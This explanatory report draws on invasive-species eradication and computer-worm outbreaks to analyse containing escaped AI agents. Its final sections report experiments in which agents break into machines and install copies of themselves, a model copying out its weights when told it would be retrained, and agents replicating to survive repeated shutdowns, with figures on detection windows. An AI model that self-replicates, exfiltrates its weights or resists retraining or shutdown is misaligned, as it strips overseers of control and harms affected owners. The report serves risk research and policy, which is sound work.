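The best-known figures for weeds come from a 2002 review by Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn, which covered 53 infestations of 18 species that a California state agency had tried to eradicate over 28 years. Crews usually eradicated infestations smaller than one hectare. They succeeded with about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares, and a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000. Above 1,000 hectares, Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success very unlikely on any realistic budget.

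In *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012) analysed 173 campaigns from around the world against weeds, plant diseases and invertebrates that attack plants. Just over half had succeeded. The researchers used a sorting algorithm to find the factors that best separated successes from failures. Among the factors managers can influence, the size of the infested area separated them best. Campaigns succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time below 4,905 hectares and 32.5 per cent of the time above it. Campaigns were likely to succeed only if they began within about four years of the pest's arrival or detection. Among the larger infestations, 46.6 per cent of campaigns that began within 11 months succeeded, compared with 15.2 per cent of those that began later.

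These thresholds are less reliable than their precision suggests. The researchers had no area data for 73 of the 173 campaigns. When an infestation had grown, they recorded its largest extent, so some campaigns may have a large recorded area because they failed. They also counted every campaign still running at the end of 2009 as a failure. When the team analyzed 136 campaigns in an earlier study with more conventional statistics, only the extent of the infestation had a significant effect.

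The record for insects looks better, partly because of how people count outcomes. The Global Eradication and Response Database lists 672 programmes against insects and their relatives between 1890 and 2010. Of these, 395 succeeded, 110 failed, and the other 167 were unfinished or had no known outcome. The success rate is 78 per cent without those 167 programmes and 59 per cent if they count as failures.

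Area also matters less in these records. Each tenfold increase divides the odds of success by only about 1.3, so a programme with an 80 per cent chance at 10 hectares would still have about a 70 per cent chance at 1,000. Ease of detection matters much more. The odds of success were about eight times higher for insects that are easy to detect, usually because traps baited with their own scent will catch them. Beetles and other insects that feed under bark or inside wood had the worst record.

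All these figures come from campaigns that somebody thought worth starting, so a high success rate is little evidence about the pests that agencies decided to leave alone. Agencies are also more willing to publish their successes than their failures. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* notes that assessments of everything a single agency has attempted are rare, and names the Californian study as an exception.

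Greenhouses had the highest eradication success rate in Pluess and colleagues' data, at 91.7 per cent. They are enclosed, and their owners have valuable crops to protect. A data centre resembles a greenhouse in both respects, but a neglected computer in somebody's spare room is more like open country.

### Two switching points

Cacho, Wise and colleagues (2004), in *Weed Invasions*, built a model to help managers decide whether to eradicate a weed, contain it or leave it alone, for example in a national park. In the model, the weed spreads outwards in a circle. Crews can contain it by destroying every seedling in a barrier zone around the edge, or eradicate it by moving the barrier inwards until no weeds remain. The model adds up the costs and benefits of each choice over 50 years, discounting them by 6 per cent a year so that later ones count for less.

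The best choice changes at two sizes of invasion, which Cacho and colleagues call switching points. Eradication stops being the best option at the first, and doing nothing becomes better than any form of control at the second. In one example, a weed spreads one kilometre a year, has seeds that last 20 years, and threatens land worth 120 Australian dollars per hectare a year. Under the model's lowest labour costs, the best choice is to eradicate the weed up to 707 hectares, contain it up to about 57,000 hectares, and leave it alone beyond that. If the land is worth only $30 per hectare a year, containment makes sense only between 661 and 707 hectares.

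How long it takes to eradicate a weed depends largely on its seed bank, the store of living seeds in the soil. Crews can't see these seeds, so they have to keep returning to cleared ground to destroy the seedlings before they flower. If half the seeds die each year, a million seeds take about 20 years to dwindle to one. If crews miss a single plant, it can replenish the seed bank and start the wait again.

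Cacho and colleagues ran the model for Scotch broom at two rates of spread and two seed lifetimes. The last column below adds a simple calculation of how long a weed that spreads steadily from a single point takes to reach the first switching point.

| Rate of spread | Seed life | Largest area worth eradicating | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km a year | 7 years | 18,800 hectares | 1.9 years |
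| 4 km a year | 20 years | 5,400 hectares | 1.0 year |
| 0.1 km a year | 7 years | 40 hectares | 3.6 years |
| 0.1 km a year | 20 years | 5 hectares | 1.3 years |

A fast-spreading weed is worth eradicating over a much larger area than a slow one because ignoring it is so expensive. But it also covers that area within two years, quite possibly before anyone has noticed it. According to *The cost of doing nothing about a sleeper weed*, people rarely detect troublesome fast spreaders while eradication is still feasible, whereas slow ones may remain removable many years after they start growing wild. In the model, it is worth giving up on eradicating slow weeds early because containing them is so cheap.

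For a fast-spreading weed with short-lived seeds, the two switching points coincide. Managers should eradicate it up to a certain size and give up beyond that, with no containment stage in between. Containment is too expensive because the barrier has to be at least as wide as the distance the weed can spread in a year. Around an infestation one kilometre in radius, a barrier 100 metres wide covers 66 hectares and costs about $230,000 a year to treat at the model's standard labour and herbicide costs. A barrier four kilometres wide covers about 7,500 hectares and costs about $27 million a year.

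Software that can reach any connected machine within seconds has no such edge to guard. Containment would have to rely on existing boundaries, such as a company's internal network, and would work only if somebody controlled the traffic across them.

### Why containment is often a poor fallback

Agencies often assume that if eradication fails, they can contain the pest instead. *Managing breaches of containment and eradication of invasive plant populations* (Fletcher, Westcott and colleagues, 2014) argues that in many cases switching to containment is not economically justified. Containment isn't always cheaper than eradication, and many management plans name it as the fallback without explaining how it would work. *A review and refinement of the concept of containment* (Grice, Murphy and colleagues, 2020) found that containment has no agreed definition and that agencies' practices have little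 connection to the limited research on it.

The traits that make a pest hard to eradicate also tend to make it hard to contain. If crews failed because they couldn't find the pest, or because it kept turning up in new places, they will have the same trouble at the boundary. *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* gives the example of foreign crayfish, which burrow out of sight. Even intensive trapping rarely eradicates them, so campaigns like this turn into suppression with no end date.

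A worked example shows what is at stake in the choice. Suppose eradication costs $5 million a year for ten years, while containment costs $1 million a year for ever. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, eradication costs $38.6 million in today's money and containment costs $20 million. But a contained pest goes on doing damage inside its boundary. Call that damage *D* million dollars a year, and let *p* be the chance that eradication succeeds. Assume that the damage continues until the campaign ends, and that managers go back to containment if it fails. In millions of dollars, the total costs are:

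containment: 20 + 20*D*

eradication: 38.6 + 7.7*D* + 12.3(1 − *p*)(*D* + 1)

The 7.7 is today's value of $1 million a year for ten years, and the 12.3 is the value of $1 million a year from the eleventh year onwards. Eradication is the cheaper choice when

*p* > 2.5/(*D* + 1)

The table gives the yearly damage above which eradication pays, at this discount rate and at a higher one.

| Chance of success | 5% discount rate | 10% discount rate |
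|---|---|---|
| 25% | $9.1 million | $24.5 million |
| 50% | $4.0 million | $11.7 million |
| 90% | $1.8 million | $6.1 million |

With an even chance of success, then, eradication pays only if the pest does more than about $4 million of damage a year. The higher discount rate roughly triples that threshold, because most of the benefits of eradication come long after the costs. In the example above from Cacho and colleagues' model, raising the discount rate from 6 to 10 per cent similarly cuts the largest area worth eradicating from 707 hectares to 227.

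The calculation may understate the cost of attempting eradication, because a pest that survives ten years of control may have spread and would then cost more to contain. It also understates the cost of containment by assuming that the pest never crosses the boundary.

It also shows why campaigns are hard to stop. If the pest does $50 million of damage a year, a 5 per cent chance of success is enough to justify starting. Money already spent doesn't count, so the required chance falls as the end appears closer. When damage is $4 million a year, managers need about a 50 per cent chance at the outset, but only about 8 per cent if they believe two more years will finish the job. If they keep believing that, the campaign can pass this test for decades. Managers therefore need to check whether their earlier forecasts came true, as well as what the next two years might achieve.

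*Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes* (Panetta, Cacho and colleagues, 2011) presents a method for estimating how much longer a weed eradication programme has to run. The method needs little data, only the infested area, the longest time the seeds can survive, and yearly records of whether crews found the weed at each site. The team tried it on branched broomrape and chromolaena, which Australian governments were then trying to eradicate. The governments have since given up on eradicating both.

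### The returns printed on the invasion curve

Many versions of the invasion curve show a return on spending for each stage: 1:100 for prevention, 1:25 for eradication, 1:5–10 for containment and 1:1–5 for asset protection. A dollar spent on prevention would save a hundred dollars later. The numbers appear in the Victorian Government's 2010 policy framework, which labels them as indicative only. Other agencies have copied them, often without the label. Nobody appears to have measured all four returns on the same pest, or even by the same method.

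The return on prevention would be the hardest to measure, because it depends on which pests would have arrived without it and how much damage they would have done. The return on eradication varies too much for a single figure to be useful. In the worked example, with a 90 per cent chance of success, eradication returns 25 times its cost compared with doing nothing only if the pest causes about $87 million of damage a year. At $10 million a year, the return is less than three times the cost.

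Economists have better evidence about costs. *Approaches for estimating benefits and costs of interventions in plant biosecurity* describes how they estimate the cost of a new eradication from earlier ones, for instance by using the historical cost per hectare for a moth, or the cost of felling and destroying trees for a wood-boring beetle. Others fit a line to data from many past programmes. In the insect database, costs rose by a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold increase in area, though only 141 of the 672 programmes had usable figures. These estimates generally cover the agency's direct spending but not losses to people who can't move their plants or sell their crops, and a benefit-cost ratio that ignores those losses makes eradication look better than it is.

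The order of the ratios is still plausible, because stopping a pest early avoids more damage and usually costs less. But the ratios rest on a guess, and applying them to AI would require another. They are also no basis for dividing up a budget, because a planner needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. If a port already inspects nearly every risky container, hiring more inspectors may return less than funding an eradication team.

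### Four decisions

Australian governments and the affected industries share the cost of eradicating plant pests under a standing agreement, as long as eradication is technically feasible and worth the money. A national committee decides when a pest no longer meets those conditions. In the two recent Australian cases below where governments gave up, the committee ruled that eradication was no longer feasible, and it did not base either decision on a calculation that the pest had become too expensive to remove.

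**Varroa mite.** Australia was the last large honey-producing country without varroa, a mite that feeds on honeybees and spreads viruses among them. In June 2022, inspectors found it in hives they kept at the port of Newcastle as an early warning. Authorities banned the movement of bees across New South Wales, destroyed all hives near known infestations, and put out poison bait for wild colonies. The plan's budget was A$132 million, including compensation for owners, and crews destroyed about 30,000 hives.

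In August and September 2023, inspectors found mites near Kempsey and then in the state's far south-west, where beekeepers truck hives to pollinate almond orchards. The national committee concluded that the mite had spread further and been present longer than previously thought, and on 19 September it ended the eradication effort. Some beekeepers had already been asking to manage the mite instead, and the campaign had destroyed other beekeepers' hives. By late 2025 the mite had also reached Victoria, Queensland and South Australia.

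The **polyphagous shot-hole borer**, a beetle about two millimetres long, tunnels into living trees and grows a fungus there for food. The fungus can kill the tree. A resident of East Fremantle, in Perth, reported the beetle in August 2021, and governments agreed on an eradication plan costing about A$41 million. Crews inspected trees across the city and cut down or pruned the infested ones. Officials restricted the movement of wood and plants throughout the metropolitan area.

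Anyone estimating the odds of eradication would have reached very different answers depending on which statistics they used. In Pluess and colleagues' data, outdoor campaigns in farmed, urban and other man-made habitats in Australasia succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time. The insect database would have suggested much lower odds, because wood borers are hard to find and treat. The insect records were the better guide in this case. In June 2025 the national committee ruled that eradication was no longer feasible, and Western Australia moved to long-term management. Residents had objected to the felling of mature trees, and conservationists worried about the forests beyond the city.

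**Emerald ash borer.** By 2021 the United States had long given up on eradicating this beetle and was trying to slow its spread. Federal rules restricted the movement of ash wood out of infested areas. The Department of Agriculture proposed ending the rules in 2018 and did so in January 2021, when the beetle was in 35 states. It said the rules had failed to stop the spread and the money would do more good if spent on wasps that parasitize the beetle. Objectors pointed out that uninfested states would lose protection. Oregon found its first infestation in 2022, but it is hard to blame the decision for this because the beetle had also spread steadily under the old rules.

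Queensland is still trying to eradicate fire ants. The Invasive Species Council, an Australian advocacy group, says the ants had probably lived around Brisbane for more than a decade before authorities detected them in 2001. They later spread across more than 400,000 hectares, over 80 times Pluess and colleagues' threshold. In 2020 the council estimated that the campaign would cost roughly A$800 million by 2027. That now looks low, since governments agreed in 2023 to a plan costing about A$593 million for the following four years alone.

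The current strategy is to treat a band around the outside of the infested area and work inwards, to eradicate the ants by 2032. Critics, including a former employee of the programme, argue that it has already failed. Supporters reply that the ants could otherwise spread over most of the continent. They can also cite the eradication of several separate incursions, including one at Gladstone in Queensland and one at Sydney's Port Botany. But crews have since found nests in northern New South Wales and, in 2025, at a mine in central Queensland hundreds of kilometres from Brisbane.

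The formula above helps to explain why governments persist. If the possible damage is large enough, it can justify the expense of a campaign long after success has become unlikely, particularly if the damage estimates come from people who want the campaign to continue. The varroa campaign ended within 15 months because new finds far outside the boundary contradicted the assumption that the mite was still mostly near Newcastle. Officials could set a similar trigger in advance for an AI loss of control. For example, they might agree to stop trying to remove every copy of the AI once copies had appeared on the networks of several unrelated owners and investigators could not explain how they got there.

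### Proving that nothing is left

When a campaign seems to be succeeding and crews stop finding the pest, someone has to decide whether it has gone. Many programmes use a rule of thumb. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report in *Invasive species eradication* that managers often wait two years without a detection for animals and three to five years for weeds. Such rules don't account for how hard anyone looked, and two years without a sighting mean little if nobody set any traps.

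Ramsey and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the pest is absent. They start with *A*, the chance that the removal work succeeded, estimated before the final searches begin. They also need *S*, the chance that those searches would find the pest if it were still present. If the searches find nothing, and assuming that they never produce false alarms, the probability of absence is

*A* / (*A* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *S*))

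Suppose managers have poisoned the rats on an island and think there is an even chance that none survived. If they then search and find no rats, they can be about 91 per cent confident that none survived, provided the search had a 90 per cent chance of finding any survivors. If the poisoning was thorough enough to give an 80 per cent chance of success, a search with a 60 per cent chance of finding survivors gives the same confidence. Evidence that the poisoning was thorough can therefore make up for a weaker search.

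To estimate *S*, researchers divide the area into small squares and work out how likely the traps or search teams are to detect an animal living in each one. They give more weight to the places the pest prefers. They usually assume that only one square is still occupied, since the last survivor is the hardest to find.

Managers can never be certain that a pest is gone, so they have to choose when to stop searching. Many declare success once they are 95 or 99 per cent confident. Another approach weighs the cost of further searching against the cost of declaring success too early. Suppose another round of searching costs $1 million and has a 60 per cent chance of finding survivors if there are any, while a false declaration would cost $50 million. Another round is worth the money as long as the chance that any survive is above about 3 per cent.

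For software, the squares would be machines and storage devices. If investigators start out 50 per cent confident that they have removed every copy, they can become 95 per cent confident only if they find nothing in a search that had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a remaining copy. Such a search might be possible for a very large model that runs only on specialised servers, provided that cloud companies in every relevant country cooperate and nobody has stored the weights elsewhere. For a small model, investigators would have to search private computers. If they can search only 60 per cent of the places where a copy could be, their confidence can't rise above about 71 per cent, however many times they scan the same machines.

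Waiting doesn't help much either. The last broom seeds will eventually die, but a file on a disconnected drive can stay usable as long as somebody keeps the drive working.

The assumption of no false alarms also fails for an open-weight model. Thousands of people may have downloaded the same file legally, so finding it on a computer would not show that an escaped agent had put it there. Authorities could at most try to establish that no unauthorised agents were running.

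The prospects are best for a model whose weights have never been public. If its developer has complete records of where the weights went, investigators can start with a high value of *A*, like managers who know their bait covered the whole island.

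## What happened when computer worms spread

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, without anybody opening a file or clicking a link. Worms are the closest precedent for AI agents that copy themselves, because they too spread across machines with thousands of different owners. Defenders have already had to search other people's computers for worms on a huge scale.

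### Four worms

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first well-known internet worm in November 1988. His program was supposed to check whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, and the extra copies made machines extremely slow. According to *Internet Quarantine* (2003), by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, the worm infected several thousand computers. The internet had only about 60,000 at the time. University programmers worked out fixes within about a day, but some administrators couldn't receive them because they had disconnected their machines to protect them.

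Code Red spread on 19 July 2001 by trying random internet addresses to find machines with a known flaw in Microsoft's web server software. It infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours, at up to 2,000 a minute. Recovering from it and its later strains cost more than $2.6 billion, by one estimate.

Slammer spread far faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 and at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 of them. The program was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data. Slammer could send copies as fast as the connection allowed, whereas Code Red had to wait for each address to answer before sending itself. Slammer contained no destructive instructions,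 but its traffic overloaded networks. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) mentions cancelled flights, failed cash machines, and trouble at an emergency call centre in Washington State. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Slammer exploited six months earlier.

Conficker appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how the research institute SRI International observed the worm's first night by monitoring unused internet addresses, which normally receive little except probes from infected machines. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed these addresses, hardly more than usual. By nine the next morning the rate was 115,000 an hour, which implies an average doubling time of under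 three hours. Later versions also spread through USB sticks and easily guessed passwords. Estimates of the peak number of infected machines range from just over 5 million to 15 million.

### Seconds to respond

The table applies the containment window formula to three of these worms and, for contrast, to COVID-19 in Wuhan. It generously assumes that responders notice the outbreak at ten cases and can handle 1,000. The table omits the Morris worm because nobody has a good estimate of its doubling time.

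| Outbreak | Doubling time | Window | Extra time from ten times the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Wuhan | 4.1 days | 27 days | 14 days |
| Conficker, first night | under 3 hours | under 20 hours | under 10 hours |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | about 4 hours | about 2 hours |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 56 seconds | 28 seconds |

At its initial rate, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm would have doubled 35 times in the five minutes someone might take to read an alert and phone a colleague. About 16 doublings are enough to go from one machine to 75,000.

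Within an hour, many network operators had blocked the type of traffic that Slammer used. Moore and colleagues point out that these filters did nothing to limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected when the first filters went up. Blocking the traffic was easy because almost nothing important used it. If the worm had travelled as ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

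When a threat spreads this fast, a response that waits for a human decision comes too late, however good the decision is. Only decisions made beforehand help, such as installing a patch or authorising software to cut connections without asking anyone. With Code Red or Conficker, there might have been time for an on-call engineer who already had the authority to act, but there would not have been time to convene a committee.

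### How fast a quarantine would have to be

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon, Geoffrey Voelker and Stefan Savage simulated a worm like Code Red to find out how quickly an automatic defence would have to work. Their model had 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second, and any vulnerable machine it hit became infected at once. Because a few lucky early hits could greatly speed up an outbreak, the researchers counted a defence as fully effective only if, in 95 per cent of the simulated outbreaks, no more than 1 per cent of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

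They compared two methods. In blacklisting, defenders identify each infected machine and everyone else blocks traffic from its address, much as health workers isolate patients one by one. In content filtering, defenders work out a signature, a stretch of data that identifies the worm, and everyone blocks traffic containing it. This is closer to vaccinating the whole population as soon as a laboratory has analysed the first case.

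Blacklisting worked if the defence reacted to each infection in less than 20 minutes. A short calculation shows where that number comes from. At ten tries a second, an infected machine takes on average

4.3 billion / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,200 seconds

or 20 minutes, to find its first victim. If the defence blocks it sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, so R is below 1. Content filtering allowed nearly two hours, because one signature stops every copy and the delay counts only once.

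These limits are somewhat too strict for Code Red. The simulated worm doubles about every 14 minutes, while the real one took 37, which would stretch the 20-minute limit to nearly an hour. The limits shrink quickly for faster worms. If each infected machine tries 100 addresses a second, blacklisting has to start within 3 minutes, and filtering within 18, to hold the worm to 10 per cent of vulnerable machines. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering has to start within 2 minutes. Slammer averaged about 4,000 a second, but fewer machines were vulnerable to it, so its speed was equivalent to roughly 830 a second in the simulation. It struck before the researchers had presented their results at a conference that spring.

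All this assumes that every machine takes part in the defence. When the researchers used a map of real networks instead, which networks took part mattered as much as how fast they responded. When three-quarters of all networks began filtering after two hours, but only their own customers' traffic, a Code Red-like worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. It infected less than 5 per cent if, after the same delay, the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered all traffic passing through them.

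The top 100 providers could not stop a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, however fast they reacted. They covered 99.7 per cent of the routes between vulnerable networks, but the worm still reached 18 per cent of the machines through the remaining 0.3 per cent. Border controls in a pandemic have a similar weakness when many infected people are trying to get in.

Filtering also depends on every copy of the worm looking the same. If each copy rewrote itself, defenders might need a separate signature for every infected machine, and filtering would then work no better than blacklisting.

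### A disease centre for the internet

In 2002, the year before Slammer, Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver proposed a "Cyber-Center for Disease Control", modelled on the American public health agency. At the time, experts mostly identified new worms by discussing them on e-mail lists, which took hours. The centre would run sensors across the internet and keep analysts on call, with a library of earlier worms for comparison. Once the analysts understood a worm, the centre would send signatures to programs around the network that could block the worm. Between outbreaks, the staff would watch for newly popular software that a worm could exploit and push for safer designs.

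The three researchers doubted that people could communicate quickly enough to keep up with the fastest worms, so they wanted detection and blocking to be automatic. They did not settle who would control the blocking programs, who would have to host them, or who would pay when one blocked something harmless.

Later efforts were more piecemeal. Savage co-founded a research centre for internet epidemiology, as his slides *Internet Outbreaks* mention, but a research centre can't order a network to block anything. Microsoft added a malware removal tool to Windows' automatic updates. In 2010 Microsoft's Scott Charney proposed that internet providers cut off infected computers and clean them before reconnecting them. Schneier (2010), in *Internet Quarantines*, traces this idea to existing products for private networks. Several governments and industry groups set up national centres that told providers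 which of their customers had infected machines and helped the owners clean them.

When Conficker arrived, the job of coordinating the defence fell to volunteers, many of whom did it on nights and weekends alongside full-time jobs.

### What the Conficker Working Group achieved

Conficker's author wanted a botnet and needed a way to send it orders. Each day every infected machine generated the same list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. The author had to register only one of them to take command, while defenders had to block all 250 every day.

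Researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists of addresses, so they could calculate future lists. In early February 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the companies that manage internet addresses began working together to register or block the addresses. ICANN, the body that coordinates the address system, waived its fees, and the Chinese authorities blocked the addresses ending in .cn. By 12 February the group had secured every address for the next ten days. This was almost twelve weeks after the first infections, and the worm had passed a million machines around the end of December.

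The worm's author responded within weeks with a new version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread across more than 100 national domains. That gave the group less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to cooperate, and most did. In March, however, the group accidentally failed to register two addresses, and more machines picked up the new version, which eventually reached nearly a million machines. It could also pass updates directly between infected machines. In April these machines began to install fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015).

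The group still kept the author from commanding most of the botnet, and its members considered this their greatest success. It is harder to say how much damage they prevented. The Rendon Group notes that the author did not seem to be trying very hard, and publicity may have scared the author off.

The members thought their greatest failure was leaving machines infected. The worm was still on more than five million computers in January 2011 (Chapman, 2011, *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*). In September 2014, more than five years after the group cut off most of the botnet, nearly a million were still infected. Asghari and colleagues used records of infected machines checking in to measure the decline in 62 countries. In the median country, the number fell by 37 per cent a year, so it halved about every 18 months. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall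 to one, longer than the 20 years in the earlier example of weed seeds in the soil.

Infections fell no faster in countries with the national centres, such as Germany, Japan and Australia, than in countries without them. Internet providers may have decided that a botnet that nobody controlled was not worth the cost of calling customers. If so, they were probably wrong, because a machine that still had Conficker was likely to be open to other attacks. About 15 per cent of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. A stricter day-by-day comparison put the overlap at 6 per cent.

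The group stopped most copies of the worm from receiving commands but left them on the infected computers. In terms of the invasion curve, this was neither eradication nor containment. Pest managers have no real equivalent, because a beetle doesn't need commands to do damage.

### How worms differ from diseases and from AI

Unlike most vaccines, a patch works immediately, but many owners are slow to install it. Owners took 16 days to fix most of the machines vulnerable to Code Red, and thousands of machines still lacked a fix after six weeks. One security company estimated that about 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch against Conficker in January 2009.

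People also vary in their resistance to a disease, whereas every unpatched machine running the same software has the same security hole. Most people recover from an infection, or at least feel ill enough to seek help. An infected computer stays infected until someone cleans it, and Conficker used so little computing power that many owners never noticed it.

The most obvious difference between a worm and an AI model is size. Slammer's packet was 404 bytes, including the addressing information. A small AI model of 15 gigabytes is about 37 million times as large. A connection of 100 megabits a second could in theory send 30,000 copies of Slammer every second, but it would take 20 minutes to send the small model and more than four and a half days to send a 5-terabyte one. On a connection a hundred times faster, these times fall to 12 seconds and just over an hour. The new copy then needs suitable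 hardware, while Slammer ran on any unpatched machine with the right database software. People would therefore probably have more time to make decisions about an escaped model than they had with Slammer, although an agent that started many downloads at once could still multiply quickly.

A worm also can't adapt its behavior as it spreads. Slammer's author made two mistakes in the code that chose random addresses. Every copy inherited them, and many copies could never reach large parts of the internet. Slammer also kept scanning long after almost nothing was left to infect, which made it easy to spot. Moore and colleagues thought that if it had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack could have taken hours or days, and many infected machines might never have been found.

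Conficker changed its methods only because a person rewrote it, and defenders could interrupt that person's access. An AI agent running on its own copy of the weights would plan on the machine it occupied, so cutting it off from outside instructions would not by itself stop it from changing its methods. An agent running on a stolen access key is more like Conficker, because it depends on a connection that someone else can close.

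## What has been measured about spreading AI agents

Researchers measured the Slammer and Conficker worms as they spread across the internet. Most of the figures for AI agents come from laboratories, where researchers supplied much of what an escaped agent would have to find for itself. The main exception is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which left more than 70,000 messages and files for investigators to read.

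### Copying a model to another machine

The UK's AI Security Institute breaks autonomous replication into component tasks, such as obtaining resources and a model's weights, installing the weights on new hardware and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that success on the institute's tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.

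An agent that scores 60 per cent on the parts of replication can have a much lower chance of completing the whole. If replication took five independent steps and an agent succeeded at each 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all five about 8 per cent of the time. If it could retry each failed step once, that would rise to about 42 per cent.

Air and colleagues, working with Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether an AI agent could break into a series of machines and copy itself to each one. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started an agent on the first. The agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough for a single data-centre processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. It broke into the second machine, installed a working copy of itself and passed on its instructions. That copy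 did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

Air and colleagues gave the agent a lot of help. They told it to break in and copy itself, and named the target. They planted a simple security hole in each target and left out the defences that a company would normally have. Every target also had a suitable processor and enough disk space. Outside the experiment, an agent would have to find such machines. They think this is probably the main obstacle, but they didn't test whether the agent could do it.

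Even with this help, most attempts failed. In separate tests against one machine, the same small model produced a working copy in 16 of 48 attempts, or 33 per cent. If every link in the chain had those odds, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries. The four-machine run shows a chain is possible, but not how likely it is. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts on a first machine, 9 per cent on a second and 6 per cent on a third. The machines had different weaknesses, so the falling rate doesn't prove the copies were getting worse. On the first machine, this model gained full control in 64 per cent of attempts, so most of its failures came afterwards, when it had to move and start the copy.

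All these percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times on the first machine, and counting those refusals as failures cuts its success rate from 19 to 7 per cent. The 7 per cent figure is the better guide to an unmodified model that receives a harmful instruction, while the 19 per cent figure applies to a model that has been trained not to refuse. Anyone with the model's weights can do that training.

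Leading commercial models improved quickly on the same test. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts. These models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of the larger Qwen model instead. The test is therefore closer to an agent installing an open-weight model on other people's computers than to Claude escaping.

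These results allow a rough calculation of R. At a success rate of 33 per cent, a copy would have to make more than three attempts before defenders removed it for R to exceed 1. At 6 per cent, it would have to make about 17. A successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every attempt takes an hour, defenders would have to remove each copy within about three hours at the higher success rate, or 17 hours at the lower one, to keep R below 1. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At that speed, R would be far above 1 if every copy could always find another suitable machine, but close to zero if copies could find hardly any.

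The doubling time has the same weakness. With one attempt an hour, a one-in-three success rate and no removals, the number of copies would double about every 2.4 hours and grow from ten to a thousand in 16 hours. That rate is similar to Conficker's on its first night, but Conficker found its own targets among millions of vulnerable computers.

### Whether agents try to copy themselves

An agent that can copy itself may never try. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as success rates rose. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control group.

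In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they are repeatedly shut down. Each agent ran a service on a cluster of computers and had permission to start and stop programs there. It was told to keep the service available and warned that running copies might disappear. An automatic process then kept removing these copies. The agent was not told to move elsewhere, but the only lasting solution was to set up a separate deployment that the process would not remove.

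The team tested 21 configurations, including some models both with and without extended reasoning. In 18 configurations, the agent started extra copies in at least some runs. Only seven ever completed the move, and they did so in 10 to 70 per cent of runs. Others kept adding copies to the group that the process was shrinking. One Mistral model added copies in every run but never moved.

These agents had a legitimate order to keep a service running, and they used a cluster they already had access to. Their behaviour shows that an ordinary instruction can lead to replication that nobody asked for. It is weak evidence about whether an agent would copy itself for its own sake, or could do so on a machine it had not been given access to. The newest models tested dated from May 2025, so the low rate of successful moves is an outdated guide to what current models could do.

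### Passing on an unsafe strategy

Wu and colleagues put their epidemic account of agent contagion into mathematical form. They call it a mutation when an agent starts breaking the rules without getting the idea from another agent. If this happens with probability *p* at each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one mutation in *M* decisions is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

An agent that goes wrong on average once in 100,000 decisions has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100,000 decisions, and a nearly 100 per cent chance in a million. Such an agent might still look safe in the largest affordable test.

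Whether the unsafe strategy then spreads depends on R. For a population of similar agents, Wu and colleagues give it as

R = (λ/γ) × *q*

where λ is the rate at which an affected agent exposes others, γ is the rate at which affected agents recover or somebody stops them, and *q* is the share of exposed agents that adopt the strategy. Suppose an affected agent exposes two others an hour and stays affected for three hours (both figures are invented). It exposes six in total, so the strategy spreads if more than one in six adopts it. Preventing mutations makes outbreaks less frequent, but leaves R unchanged. Lowering R requires fewer contacts, more resistant agents or a quicker response.

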